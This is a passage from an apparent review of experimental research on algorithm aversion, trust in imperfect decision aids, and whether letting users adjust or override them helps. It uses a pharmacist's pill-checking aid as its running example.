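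Study 3b gives little support to the common explanation that people want a chance of a perfect answer and think only a human can provide one. Participants in every condition thought the model was more likely than they were to predict a rank exactly. Among the individuals who held this view, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Participants also rated humans above the model at learning from mistakes and getting better with practice, which suggests that they expected people to improve. That would make a human's past errors a poorer guide to the future. Participants had little time to improve before the paid forecasts, but a pharmacist might reasonably expect to learn from a mistake that unchanging software will repeat.

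Participants also had to let either the model or the human make every paid forecast, which is a more restrictive choice than most users of a decision aid face. People behave differently when they can adjust the forecasts, and someone who refuses to hand over all ten decisions might still want the advice.

Other experiments, such as those by Rieger and colleagues in the previous section, come closer to testing the effect of a single error. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a simulated system with an aid that identified faults. They varied how long participants worked with the aid before it failed and whether this was the first or second failure. Failures affected trust more than correct recommendations did. They also affected complacency and automation bias more, which suggests that a visible error can make people check the aid more carefully. More careful checking would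 help in a pharmacy, as long as the aid stays on.

### More errors, and errors on easy cases

Varying only the number of errors people see gives a cleaner test than comparing people who saw an algorithm with people who didn't. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, ran such a test with 577 US adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail on one, three or five. They then saw a summary of its record and bid for the chance to use it themselves, earning 50 cents for a successful diagram. For each task, the computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth, so the bids measure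 reliance with money at stake.

The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. More errors reduced reliance, but by less than the counting method in the previous section would predict. An observer who starts at Beta(1,1) and sees nine successes and one failure estimates the tool's accuracy at 0.83, so a chance at 50 cents is worth about $0.42. After five failures in ten, the estimate is 0.50 and the chance is worth $0.25. The predicted value therefore falls by 40%, while the actual bids fell by 22%. The bids were low throughout, perhaps because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and doubted their skill. But if clumsy instructions reduced the tool's value by the same percentage in each case, the predicted fall would still be 40%.

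This makes it harder to argue that people abandon a tool after its first mistake. Anthis and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that people stop using simple algorithmic tools after "even minor mistakes", but the errors of Dietvorst's MBA model were not minor, averaging 23 percentiles. Every participant in the Anthis experiment saw at least one failure, so the experiment can't measure the effect of the first one. Its tool also draws diagrams rather than advising on decisions, although the choice of whether to use it is similar.

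Errors on easy cases may damage trust in an aid more than errors on hard ones. If an aid rejects a bottle of large blue capsules because it has mistaken them for small white tablets, a pharmacist may doubt that it can help with hard cases. Two older experiments on detecting targets support this. In the first, the aid missed targets either on trials that people found easy or on trials they found difficult. Participants whose aid failed on easy trials also trusted it less on the difficult ones and disagreed with it more there, which made their overall performance worse. The second experiment found similar effects for misses and false alarms.

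Anthis and colleagues expected to find the same thing and mostly did not. They made the tool fail on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. The average bid was $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. On a questionnaire about how useful participants expected AI to be, the change was slightly worse after easy failures than after hard ones. People may therefore think less of a tool that fails on something simple without paying much less to use it, which would be another case of trust changing without a similar change in reliance.

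Differences between the tasks may also explain the disagreement. In the detection experiments, participants searched for the targets themselves, so they could see at once when the aid had missed something obvious. In the diagram experiment, participants watched someone else's instructions succeed or fail and then read a summary of the success rate, which was a better basis for judgement than their surprise at one bad diagram. A pharmacist who opens a bottle and finds exactly the right capsules is more like the people searching for targets. She may misjudge the aid, because a task that is easy for her may be hard for software, and an aid that fails on shiny capsules under a bright lamp can still be excellent at reading faint imprints.

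### When a professional makes the mistake

Whether people punish machines more than humans for mistakes depends on which humans the machines are compared with. In Dietvorst's studies, the human was the participant or another volunteer. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, instead tested reactions to a professional. They had 157 people play a student planning courses with an academic adviser. In half of the conditions, the adviser at first missed that a chosen course was invalid. Then either the adviser found the problem in a rule book or an AI assistant pointed it out. Everyone in the study ended up with a correct schedule.

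Without AI, people who saw the adviser's brief lapse rated the adviser's trustworthiness at 64 out of 100 on average, compared with 85 among those who saw no error. Willingness to use the same adviser again fell from 6.4 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale. This drop was smaller when an AI monitored the conversation automatically (from 5.9 to 5.3), but the differences between the versions were too uncertain to show that the AI reduced the error's effect.

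Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) then repeated the design with 166 people who watched a video of a technician scanning a patient's leg for a blood clot. In the error conditions, the technician twice lost the vein or produced a poor image and then corrected the problem. In the pooled data from both experiments, errors lowered every rating of the human professional but did not detectably change ratings of the AI.

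Because the AI never made a mistake in either experiment, the results don't show algorithm aversion in reverse, in which people would blame the human for errors but excuse the machine. The researchers also did not test whether trust fell more for the human than for the AI. Surprisingly, the AI gained no detectable trust by catching the professional's errors. If patients react in the same way, a pharmacy can't count on its aid's successful catches to make patients trust it more, and a pharmacist may lose some of their trust when the aid corrects her in front of them.

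In the medical experiment, viewers rated the technician's expertise at 5.7 out of 7 when the AI monitored the scan automatically and 5.0 when the technician asked it for help. A technician who used only a reference book scored 4.6, which was not detectably different from asking the AI. Technicians who opted in to AI advice therefore looked no less competent than those who worked without AI, but less competent than those with automatic monitoring. The adviser experiment showed no such difference.

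### From one choice to continued use

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single-session experiments. Dietvorst's laboratory studies took about 20 minutes each, and their main outcome was one choice. Anthis and colleagues hid participants' own results until the end so that nobody could learn from them. These methods are sensible for measuring an immediate reaction, but they don't show whether it lasts even until the next day. For example, someone who rejects an aid may want it back after doing badly alone.

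Filiz and colleagues (2021) asked participants to predict whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds, with the help of an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. Participants earned money for correct predictions and learned the result after every round. Their aversion to the algorithm declined as they came to judge their own success rate more accurately. Unlike Dietvorst's participants, they could choose again after each failure and see what their choice had cost, which is feedback a pharmacist seldom gets at work.

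Habit may matter more than either trust or learning. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days. They could easily switch each part of the plant between manual and automatic control. One part failed from time to time. Some people preferred manual control and others automatic, but they rarely switched during a session, even after a failure. The faults occurred under both kinds of control, so switching would not necessarily have helped.

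An experiment also makes it unusually easy to reject the aid, because the researcher stops the task, asks whether to keep using the aid and offers two answers. At work, the pharmacist has to think of switching the aid off, find the setting and perhaps justify herself to a manager, while the queue grows. If she did switch it off, the same obstacles would keep it off after she had calmed down.

Errors also came faster in the diagram experiment than they might at work. Participants saw between one and five failures in ten attempts, within minutes of first using the tool. A pharmacist using a good aid might see one false alarm after months of experience and a hundred correct answers. The counting model predicts that this late error will barely change her trust, while all-or-none thinking predicts that it could still end it. A 20-minute experiment with newcomers cannot show which prediction is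 right.

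## Experiments on letting users adjust, override or switch off an aid

In the 2015 forecasting studies, participants had to rely entirely on either the model or their own judgment for the paid forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) let people who chose the model change its forecasts. Their results are the main evidence that control makes people more willing to use an imperfect aid. Control does not necessarily lead to better decisions, because people who accept an aid may then make its advice worse by changing it.

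### Changing a forecast by a few points

All three of their experiments used the same task. Participants read nine facts about a real American high school student, such as the student's favourite subject and hoped-for job, and predicted the student's percentile on a standardised maths test. The model used the same nine facts. The researchers told everyone beforehand that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so participants knew it made errors but had not seen any.

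In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory made 20 forecasts each, for a bonus of up to $5 that shrank as their average error grew. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four conditions:

- **Can't change:** they chose between the model's forecasts, exactly as they stood, and their own.
- **Adjust by 10:** they had the same choice, but those who chose the model could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.
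- **Change 10:** they had the same choice, but those who chose the model could replace 10 of its 20 forecasts with any number.
- **Use freely:** they had no choice to make. They saw each of the model's forecasts and then entered any number they liked.

Only 32% of people chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast and 73% of those who could replace half of them. People who chose the model and had some control over its forecasts changed them by only about 5 percentiles on average, while people who could use the model freely changed them by 8. All three groups with some control made smaller errors and earned more than the group without it. Nobody in the free-use group had an average error above 28 percentiles, but some people who worked without the model had much larger errors.

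Study 2 tested how little control was enough by giving 816 online participants the same choice, with different limits on the changes they could make.

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

The differences between the last three rows could be due to chance. With a limit of 2 percentiles, even a perfect adjustment could only reduce an error of 17.5 percentiles to 15.5, so people can't have chosen the model mainly because they expected to fix its mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but care little about how much they have.

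People seem to want some control over a forecast whether it comes from an algorithm or another person. In a supplementary study with about 2,000 people, permission to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46% to 69%. When the forecasts came from another person, the same permission raised the share choosing them from 21% to 41%, a similar increase.

### Whether people stay after feedback

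Participants in the first two studies made their choice before they had any results. The 818 participants in Study 3 made two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, the researchers assigned half of them to use the model unchanged, a quarter to adjust it by up to 10 percentiles and a quarter to use it freely. Participants then learned their average error and earnings, and chose whether to use the model alone, their own judgement alone or the model with changes in the second round. Some could change the model's forecasts by at most 10 percentiles, while others had no limit.

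More than 80% of people in every group chose the model in some form. Of those who had adjusted it within the limit, 53% chose to do so again, and 51% of those who had used it freely chose that option again. Having had control also made people more willing to give it up. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to change the forecasts chose the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had not. Part of that gap may exist because people who used the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had no evidence of how poor those would have been.

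People kept using an adjustable model after learning how far off it had been. It is less clear how much the control contributed, because everyone in the second round could choose an adjustable version. Testing this would require a comparison group that could only use the model unchanged or not at all. The feedback was also milder than opening a bottle marked with a red cross and finding the right drug inside, because participants saw one average error for ten forecasts rather than ten separate misses.

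The second-round errors depended on the method people chose:

| Method | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own judgement alone | 24.5 |

The gap between the first two rows could be due to chance. Because people picked their own method, some of the other differences may reflect differences between the people who chose each one. But the researchers randomly chose which people had a limit on their adjustable option, and those people did better overall.

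The first round gives the clearest evidence on accuracy because nobody could refuse the model. People who used it unchanged made the smallest errors. Those who could adjust it within the limit did slightly worse, though the difference could be due to chance, and those who could change it freely did clearly worse. The difference in bonus was small, about one cent out of 19. Control made the forecasts no better, and sometimes worse, when it could not increase the number of people using the model.

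These experiments provide only limited evidence about a pill checker. A model whose forecasts nobody can change is not a decision aid, and a pharmacist who can override every red cross already has more control than the people who moved forecasts by 2 percentiles. The results therefore suggest that taking away her ability to override the aid would make her less willing to use it, but they don't show that adding an off switch would make her more willing.

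### Repeating the result

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a new task and 280 people. Participants used the weather and the time of day to predict how many bikes people would rent in a given hour. The average was 190, and participants were told that the model was off by about 80. Of those who had to use the model's predictions unchanged or go without them, 51.1% chose the model, compared with 73.9% of those who could adjust the predictions by up to 50 bikes. A third group saw the predictions and could change them freely.

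The average error was 128.3 bikes with the fixed model, 109.5 with the adjustable one and 100.0 with free use, though the difference between the last two could be chance. Dietvorst found the reverse order, with a limit on changes improving accuracy. The likely reason is that all free users saw the model's predictions, while a quarter of the adjustable group chose to work without the model.

Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether an explanation could have the same effect as control. About half of the participants saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the model's prediction. Of those who had a choice, 63.9% chose the model after seeing the graphs and 60.2% chose it without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors were slightly smaller with the graphs, but the researchers estimate that they would have needed 1,289 people to detect an effect of that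 size reliably, so a small benefit is still possible. Participants saw the graphs before they knew that they would have to choose, and nobody checked whether they had studied them.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested two kinds of control with paid participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Outcome control is power over how a prediction enters the final decision, and process control is power over how the model is built. They only partly replicated the earlier benefit of outcome control and reported problems with reproducibility. Letting people choose the algorithm that trained the model reduced aversion, but letting them change which facts went into it did not. People who had both kinds of control were no more willing to use the model than people who had one.

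*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews research on business forecasting and reports that giving users control over the model and its settings can make them more satisfied and less inclined to alter the forecasts later. People don't always pick the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst. In a pharmacy, the nearest equivalent would be letting staff try two pill checkers and help decide which one to buy. None of these studies tested that, and the staff's say in the purchase might mean little to a pharmacist who joins a year later.

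### When users make the advice worse

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same maths-test task but got a less welcome result. Its 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, could get each prediction from an algorithm or from another person. The researchers selected predictions so that the two sources never differed by more than 2 percentiles, and told participants that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the prediction unchanged, while the other could change it by any amount.

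Participants who couldn't change the algorithm's prediction chose to use the algorithm 66% of the time, and those who could change it chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often. Participants who could make changes were also more confident in the predictions they submitted (48 out of 100, compared with 41), but their average error was slightly higher (18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4).

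Participants were no better at catching serious mistakes. Sele and Chugunova classed about a quarter of the predictions as large errors, meaning they were off by at least 26 percentiles. Participants changed 60% of these and 64% of the rest. When they made a change, they moved the large errors by 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3. The researchers conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake".

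That verdict is fair for this task, but participants had little chance to spot the model's errors. They saw only the facts that the model used and never learned the right answers, so they could not tell a student with an ordinary profile and an exceptional score from other students with similar profiles. A pharmacist who can open the bottle has information that the camera lacks, and may find large errors, such as a capsule in place of a tablet, the easiest to see.

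People who are free to reject advice reject a lot of good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with a sample from the military academy at West Point on an aeroplane identification task. The first group rejected correct advice 45.1% of the time and the second 44.4%, and both groups did this more often than they accepted wrong advice. The power to reject advice doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice either. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants in criminal cases with support from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support affected their judgements, even though they made the decisions themselves.

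### How control can both help and hurt

A little algebra reconciles the studies in which control improved accuracy with the one in which it didn't. Let a be the aid's average error, h the average error of people who turn it down, and c the error that users add by changing its advice. If control raises the share of people who use the aid from u₀ to u₁, the average error falls by

(u₁ − u₀)·(h − a) − u₁·c.

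The net effect of giving users control over an aid depends on how much is gained from people who would otherwise have gone without it, and how much users worsen its advice when they change it.

The bike experiment allows a rough estimate of both parts, assuming that the model's error was 80 bikes on the questions participants answered and that people who turned it down had the same average error whichever version they were offered. In the group offered the fixed model, the 51.1% who used it had an error of 80, so the other 48.9% must have averaged about 179 for the group average to be 128.3. In the group offered the adjustable model, the 26.1% who worked alone are assumed to have averaged 179 too, so the 73.9% who used the model must have averaged about 85 for the group average to be 109.5.

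On these assumptions, users' changes added about 5 bikes to the model's error. Giving people control led another 22.8% of them to use the model, and each of them avoided about 99 bikes of error, which reduced the average error across everyone by 22.5 bikes. Because 73.9% of people used the model when they had control, their changes added back an average of 3.7 bikes, leaving the observed improvement of 18.8. Control would have increased the average error only if users' changes had added more than about 30 bikes each, six times the estimated amount.

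In the Zurich experiment, people who turned down the algorithm got equally good advice from a person, so h − a was zero. Wider use of the algorithm couldn't improve anyone's accuracy, so there was no gain to offset the damage.

A workplace can resemble either experiment. If a pharmacy's software shows the aid's verdict on every screen and staff read it, few more people could start using the aid, and the result depends almost entirely on what staff do with the advice. If half the staff bypass the aid, there is much more to gain from getting people to use it. c can also be negative, meaning that users improve the advice. In the bike experiment, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those 68 had seen its predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues also accept that large changes may help when people have important information that the algorithm lacks.

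The formula treats all errors alike, which is reasonable for bikes but not for medicines. For a pill checker, a and h would have to be the expected harm per bottle rather than the average error.

### Moving between manual and automatic

The participants in these forecasting studies chose a method for a whole batch of forecasts, but someone running a machine can change their mind from one minute to the next. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments on such changes in a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could switch between manual and automatic control, as with the orange juice plant in the previous section. They rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

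The research led to a simple rule that people use an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves. If a false alarm lowered two pharmacists' trust in an aid from 80 to 70 out of 100, a trainee who rated her own skill at 50 would leave it on, while a colleague who rated hers at 75 would switch it off. The rule may help explain why a visible error can make one person stop using an aid but not another.

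Lee's statistical model combined trust and self-confidence with each operator's standing bias for or against automation. It accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers, and a further experiment with different faults gave similar support. These figures are high for research on behaviour, but they don't measure the effect of trust alone, since the biases reflected people's general attitudes to automation. A fault's effect on trust was spread over several trials.

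Wiczorek and Meyer's *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation* applies the rule to alarm systems, which are closer to a pill checker. It starts from the observation that operators often rely on an alarm so little that the two together are worse at telling real problems from harmless ones than the alarm alone. Under the rule, this could happen because people trust the alarm too little or their own judgment too much. Better information about the alarm would help with the first problem, and feedback on people's own mistakes would help with the second.

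People switch to manual control more readily than they leave it, although the rule implies that they should do both equally readily. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, examined what operators of the simulated plant did before severe accidents. Operators switched to manual when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances spoiled their manual control, and some continued by hand until the plant failed catastrophically. Effort doesn't explain the difference, because engaging the automation took the same number of keystrokes as a manual command.

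This bias matters more for an off switch than any finding from the forecasting studies. A pharmacist who switches an aid off after it performs badly one morning may leave it off that afternoon even if she performs worse. She would also have less warning than the plant operators, who could see their process going wrong, because she would seldom hear about a misfilled bottle she had approved.

Some of this behaviour may also occur with human partners. *The dynamics of trust* compared automation with human partners in two more process-control experiments and found that trust affected how people handed over tasks in the same way for both, but less strongly when the partner was human. A 2021 attempt to replicate a related pasteuriser study from 1996 failed, according to FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a database of replication studies. This is a reason for caution about how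 trust develops in these simulations, though it doesn't directly concern the bias towards manual control.

### Automation that the user starts

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a report from a US Army laboratory, describes a computer simulation in which 17 military aviators had to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources all at once. They could start or stop automation for any of the four tasks at any time. The software also prompted them to start it when their performance dropped too low. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that was 90% reliable.

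Aviators scored about one point higher on the task for every additional 10% of the time they had the automation on, but they didn't find the work any less demanding. They used it about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%. Their trust ratings, both before the experiment and after each trial, didn't predict how much they used it.

The type of task mattered far more. Over 68 trials, aviators started the automation themselves 59 times for managing resources and 51 times for tracking the target, but only 25 times for communications and 24 times for monitoring systems. The first two tasks are natural ones to hand over because they need constant attention. But when aviators were prompted, they were more likely to follow the prompt if their workload was high, whatever the task.

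Ranes and colleagues found that aviators used the automation longer when they started it unprompted than when they started it after a prompt, and they take this as evidence that people's own choice plays a critical role. A simpler explanation is timing, because a prompt appeared only after performance had dropped, so anyone who waited for it had less of the five minutes left. Aviators also chose when to start, and those who started early may have been keener on automation. Separating these explanations would require randomly assigning people to start the automation themselves or wait for a prompt.

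The study found no effect of reliability, but with 17 people and such short trials, it could easily have missed a moderate one. The aviators may not have had time to notice which version they had. The researchers suggest that they may also have thought 70% was good enough when they had three other tasks to manage. The study also found no link between trust and use. This may not contradict Lee's results, because his model included self-confidence, which the aviators did not rate. If the rule is right, trust ratings alone will predict use poorly in any group whose members differ widely in self-confidence.

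The automation in the pasteuriser and the aviation simulation did the work itself, whereas a pill checker only gives advice. An aviator who switches on the automation has one less task, but a pharmacist who switches on a pill checker has more to read and still has to decide about the bottle. She therefore has less reason to keep it on when she is busy, and false alarms give her a reason to switch it off.

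### Other remedies, and forms of control still to test

Giving users control is one of several remedies that researchers have tried for algorithm aversion. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effects from 32 experimental studies of such remedies and found a modest average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. If people's willingness to use an algorithm follows a bell curve, the average person who received a remedy would be more willing to use one than about 59% of those who did not.

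The effects of adjustability are mostly larger than that. Converting percentages to standard deviations by a standard method gives about 1.05 for the rise from 32% to 76% in Dietvorst's first study, 0.53 for his second and 0.55 for the bike experiment. It gives only 0.18 for the Zurich experiment, where people chose between two sources of advice rather than deciding whether to give up their own judgement. Adjustability seems to matter most when people would otherwise have to follow the aid completely.

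Capogrosso and colleagues found the largest effect, 0.55, for changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm. Their examples of promising changes are telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither gives users any control, so the figure can't be used to estimate the effect of control. The pooled effects also measure aversion rather than the quality of decisions, so a message that persuaded people to use a poor aid would count as a success.

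The best-tested form of control, making small adjustments to the aid's output, is the least useful for a pill checker because a "reject" decision can't be moved by 2 percentiles. The closest match in these experiments is the condition in which people could replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts, but a pharmacy could hardly limit how often a pharmacist overrides the aid. Pharmacists could help set the threshold at which the aid rejects a bottle, which would be a kind of process control. Cheng and Chouldechova's mixed results give no firm reason to expect that this would make them more willing to use the aid.

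None of these experiments let people mute one class of advice and keep the rest. None let people switch off a purely advisory aid after a visible error and then recorded how long it stayed off and what they missed during that time. A trial that did so would need to run for weeks rather than minutes. It could also compare an ordinary off switch with one that turns the aid back on at the start of each shift, so that a pharmacist who still wanted it off would have to switch it off again.

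## Experiments with pharmacists checking pills

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers doing a task that was new to them. Researchers at the University of Michigan have tested decision aids with licensed pharmacists, who checked photographs of filled bottles and rated their trust in an imperfect aid after each check. These experiments come closest to the example of the pharmacist with the red cross on her screen, although none of them let participants switch the aid off.

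### How the aid identifies a pill

In an ordinary pharmacy, staff take the drug from stock, count it and put it in a labelled bottle. A pharmacist then opens the bottle and compares the pills with a reference picture or description. This check is still necessary with barcodes because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, the barcode on a package may not match what ends up in the bottle.

The Michigan aid works from a photograph of the open bottle. The researchers trained a neural network on a year of photographs from a mail-order pharmacy, where a robot fills each bottle and photographs the contents. The network analyses each new photograph 50 times, each time with a different random selection of its internal connections turned off. Each run gives a probability for every drug product the network can recognise, and the software picks the product with the highest average probability. It then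 compares that product with the prescribed drug to produce the four ticks or crosses on the pharmacist's screen, where a single cross means "reject".

A green tick beside "colour" means that the drug the software has picked is the same colour as the prescribed one, not that the software has measured the colour of the pills. If the bottle holds the right white, round tablets but the software mistakes them for a different drug that is also white and round, it will show ticks for colour and shape and probably a cross for the imprint.

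Some pharmacists also saw a histogram of the 50 probabilities for the chosen drug. A narrow green peak meant that the runs gave similar results, while a wide spread of colours meant that the prediction was uncertain.

The network normally identifies 98.46% of photographs correctly. For the first pharmacist experiment, the researchers picked out many of the photographs that it got wrong, so it identified only 79 of 100 bottles correctly. It gave the right advice on 82, because in three cases it mistook one wrong drug for another and so still rejected the bottle.

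### Trust after misses and confident errors

In the first half of 2023, 30 pharmacists each checked 100 bottles with the aid and 100 without it, in random order. Half of the pharmacists saw the histogram. Three papers report on these 30 pharmacists, so the papers' findings are not independent.

Kim and colleagues (2025) found that pharmacists who saw the histogram trusted the aid more at the end than those who didn't, but the evidence is weak. They tested only for an increase, which gave a p-value of 0.04. A test for a change in either direction would have given about 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Average trust over all 100 bottles was 77 with the histogram and 70 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The histogram group was also about seven years younger on average and included five hospital pharmacists, compared with one in the other group.

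Trust fell more after errors than it rose after correct advice, a negativity bias also found in other groups. It also fell roughly half a standard deviation more after a miss than after a false alarm. That makes sense if pharmacists were thinking of the patient. One said of false alarms that AI "should be there as a cautionary tool". But each pharmacist saw only two misses, and everyone saw the bottles in the same order, so something unusual about those two bottles could have affected the result. Without the histogram, the difference between misses and false alarms could have been due to chance.

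Pharmacists lost more trust in the aid after misses when they could see the histogram. Kim and colleagues suggest that this was because the histogram showed high certainty when the aid approved the wrong drug, so the aid appeared confident in its error. Showing uncertainty can protect trust only if the aid is uncertain when it is wrong.

The histogram also made pharmacists trust the aid less when it correctly rejected a misfilled bottle, even though catching misfills is the main reason to have the aid. After these rejections, trust rose among pharmacists without the histogram but fell among those with it. The histogram showed a wide spread of colours for 16 of the 22 correct rejections, and one pharmacist reported being "even less trusting of the AI tool" on seeing this.

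### What the pharmacists decided

Lower trust did not stop pharmacists from following the advice. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports how often the same 30 people made the right decision. The figures for unaided decisions cover all misfilled or all correctly filled bottles, because there was no advice to group them by.

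| Bottle and advice | Bottles per person | Unaided | Plain aid | Aid with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misfilled, aid rejects** | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| **Misfilled, aid approves** | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| **Correct, aid approves** | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| **Correct, aid rejects** | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| **All bottles** | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Pharmacists who saw the histogram followed correct rejections more often than those who didn't, even though their trust fell in these cases. A trust rating taken after such a bottle would have been a misleading measure of whether they followed the advice.

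The plain aid did best in the bottom row, where holding back a good bottle counts the same as sending out a wrong drug. Sending out a wrong drug matters most to patients, and pharmacists made that error least often with the histogram. They passed about 19% of misfilled bottles when working alone, 9% with the plain aid and 5% with the histogram. The comparison with unaided work is less certain because pharmacists working alone saw a different set of photographs, which may have been harder.

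Lester and colleagues describe the histogram as a safeguard against bad advice to approve a misfilled bottle. This claim rests on a difference of two decisions, since 25 of 30 were correct with the histogram (83.3%) and 23 of 30 without it (76.7%). Each set of 30 came from 15 people judging two bottles each.

They also argue that the histogram made people cautious, so that they rejected more bottles whatever the aid advised. The table doesn't support this for false alarms, where the group with the histogram rejected fewer good bottles (13.8%, compared with 18.8%). That group did reject more of the good bottles the aid had approved (5.9%, compared with 0.8%), but the histogram was solid green for all of these. One or two unusually cautious people in a group of 15 may explain the difference better than the display does.

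The most important result for user control is that when pharmacists passed a misfilled bottle, they had usually overridden a correct warning from the aid. With the plain aid, they passed about 34 misfilled bottles out of 360, and the aid had correctly rejected 27 of them. With the histogram, they passed 18, of which the aid had correctly rejected 13.

If a person misses 18.8% of misfills, the aid misses 8.3% and their misses are unrelated, both should miss only 1.6%. The actual rates were three and six times as high, mainly because of these overrides. Pharmacists using the plain aid passed slightly more misfills than the aid would have alone. They had some reason to doubt its warnings, since 16 of its 38 rejections were false alarms, and they could not open the bottle to check.

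False alarms also took the most time. With the plain aid, pharmacists spent 9.3 seconds on each false alarm and 6.3 seconds on each correct rejection. With the histogram, they spent 7.6 and 5.4 seconds. Compared with working alone, the aid with the histogram saved time except on false alarms, while the plain aid saved none.

### Where they looked

People may stop checking for themselves when they have a decision aid. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, used the pharmacists' webcams to track their eyes during the same experiment. When the aid was available, pharmacists directed 19–26% of their looks at its display, and in about 42% of trials they looked at the ticks and crosses first. But they spent no less time on the photograph of the filled bottle, with a median of 0.80 seconds both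 unaided and with the plain aid, and 0.92 seconds with the histogram.

These results are mildly reassuring, but they come from sessions of about an hour in which participants knew a camera was tracking their eyes. They also don't show that pharmacists looked harder when the aid approved the wrong drug. Pharmacists looked at the filled bottle for a median of 1.30 seconds when the advice was wrong and 0.81 seconds when it was right, but 16 of the 18 wrong recommendations were false alarms. The extra half-second is therefore mostly time spent double-checking after a red cross.

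### When the aid confirms the user's own mistake

A miss may be especially dangerous if the person who made the mistake is also the one checking it. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, designed a task around this possibility for 35 students. Students saw a three-dimensional shape and chose which of five pictures showed it from another angle. The aid then tried to identify the shape they had chosen, much as a pill checker tries to identify what someone has put in a bottle. Finally, students said whether their first answer was right.

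Sometimes a student chose the wrong picture and the aid mistook it for the right one, which the researchers call incorrect reassurance. Students gave the right final answer in only 24% of these cases, and their trust fell by 7.0 points out of 100 after they saw the correct answer. When the aid mistook the wrong picture for a different wrong shape, its identification was also incorrect, but it still indicated that the student's choice was wrong. Students then gave the right final answer in 63% of cases, and their trust fell by only 0.8 points. They seem to have judged the aid by whether its advice helped rather than by whether its identification was accurate. According to the abstract of *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, the second-largest fall in trust came when students had chosen correctly and the aid was wrong.

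The pharmacists did much better than 24% when the aid approved a misfilled bottle, but they had not filled the bottles themselves. In a real pharmacy, a technician or robot often fills the bottle and the pharmacist then checks it. However, nearly a third of US community pharmacists work alone, according to a figure that Tsai and colleagues cite. A pharmacist who has just filled a bottle and sees four green ticks is closer to the students' position.

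### Advice from the start or only on disagreement

In a second trial, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared an aid that showed its ticks and crosses from the start with one that appeared only after the pharmacist had decided, and only if its result differed from the pharmacist's decision. Pharmacists who find an aid distracting might accept the second design. Fifty pharmacists each checked 100 bottles with each design and 100 with no aid. The aid identified 79% of bottles correctly and had no histogram.

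The timing of the advice made little difference to trust overall. Trust ratings moved by an average of 6.1 points per bottle when advice was visible from the start and 5.6 when it appeared only on disagreement, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers highlight the drop in trust when the aid wrongly rejected a correctly filled bottle, which was 17.8 points when advice appeared only on disagreement and 16.0 points when it was visible from the start. They conclude that wrongly challenging an expert's correct decision is particularly damaging.

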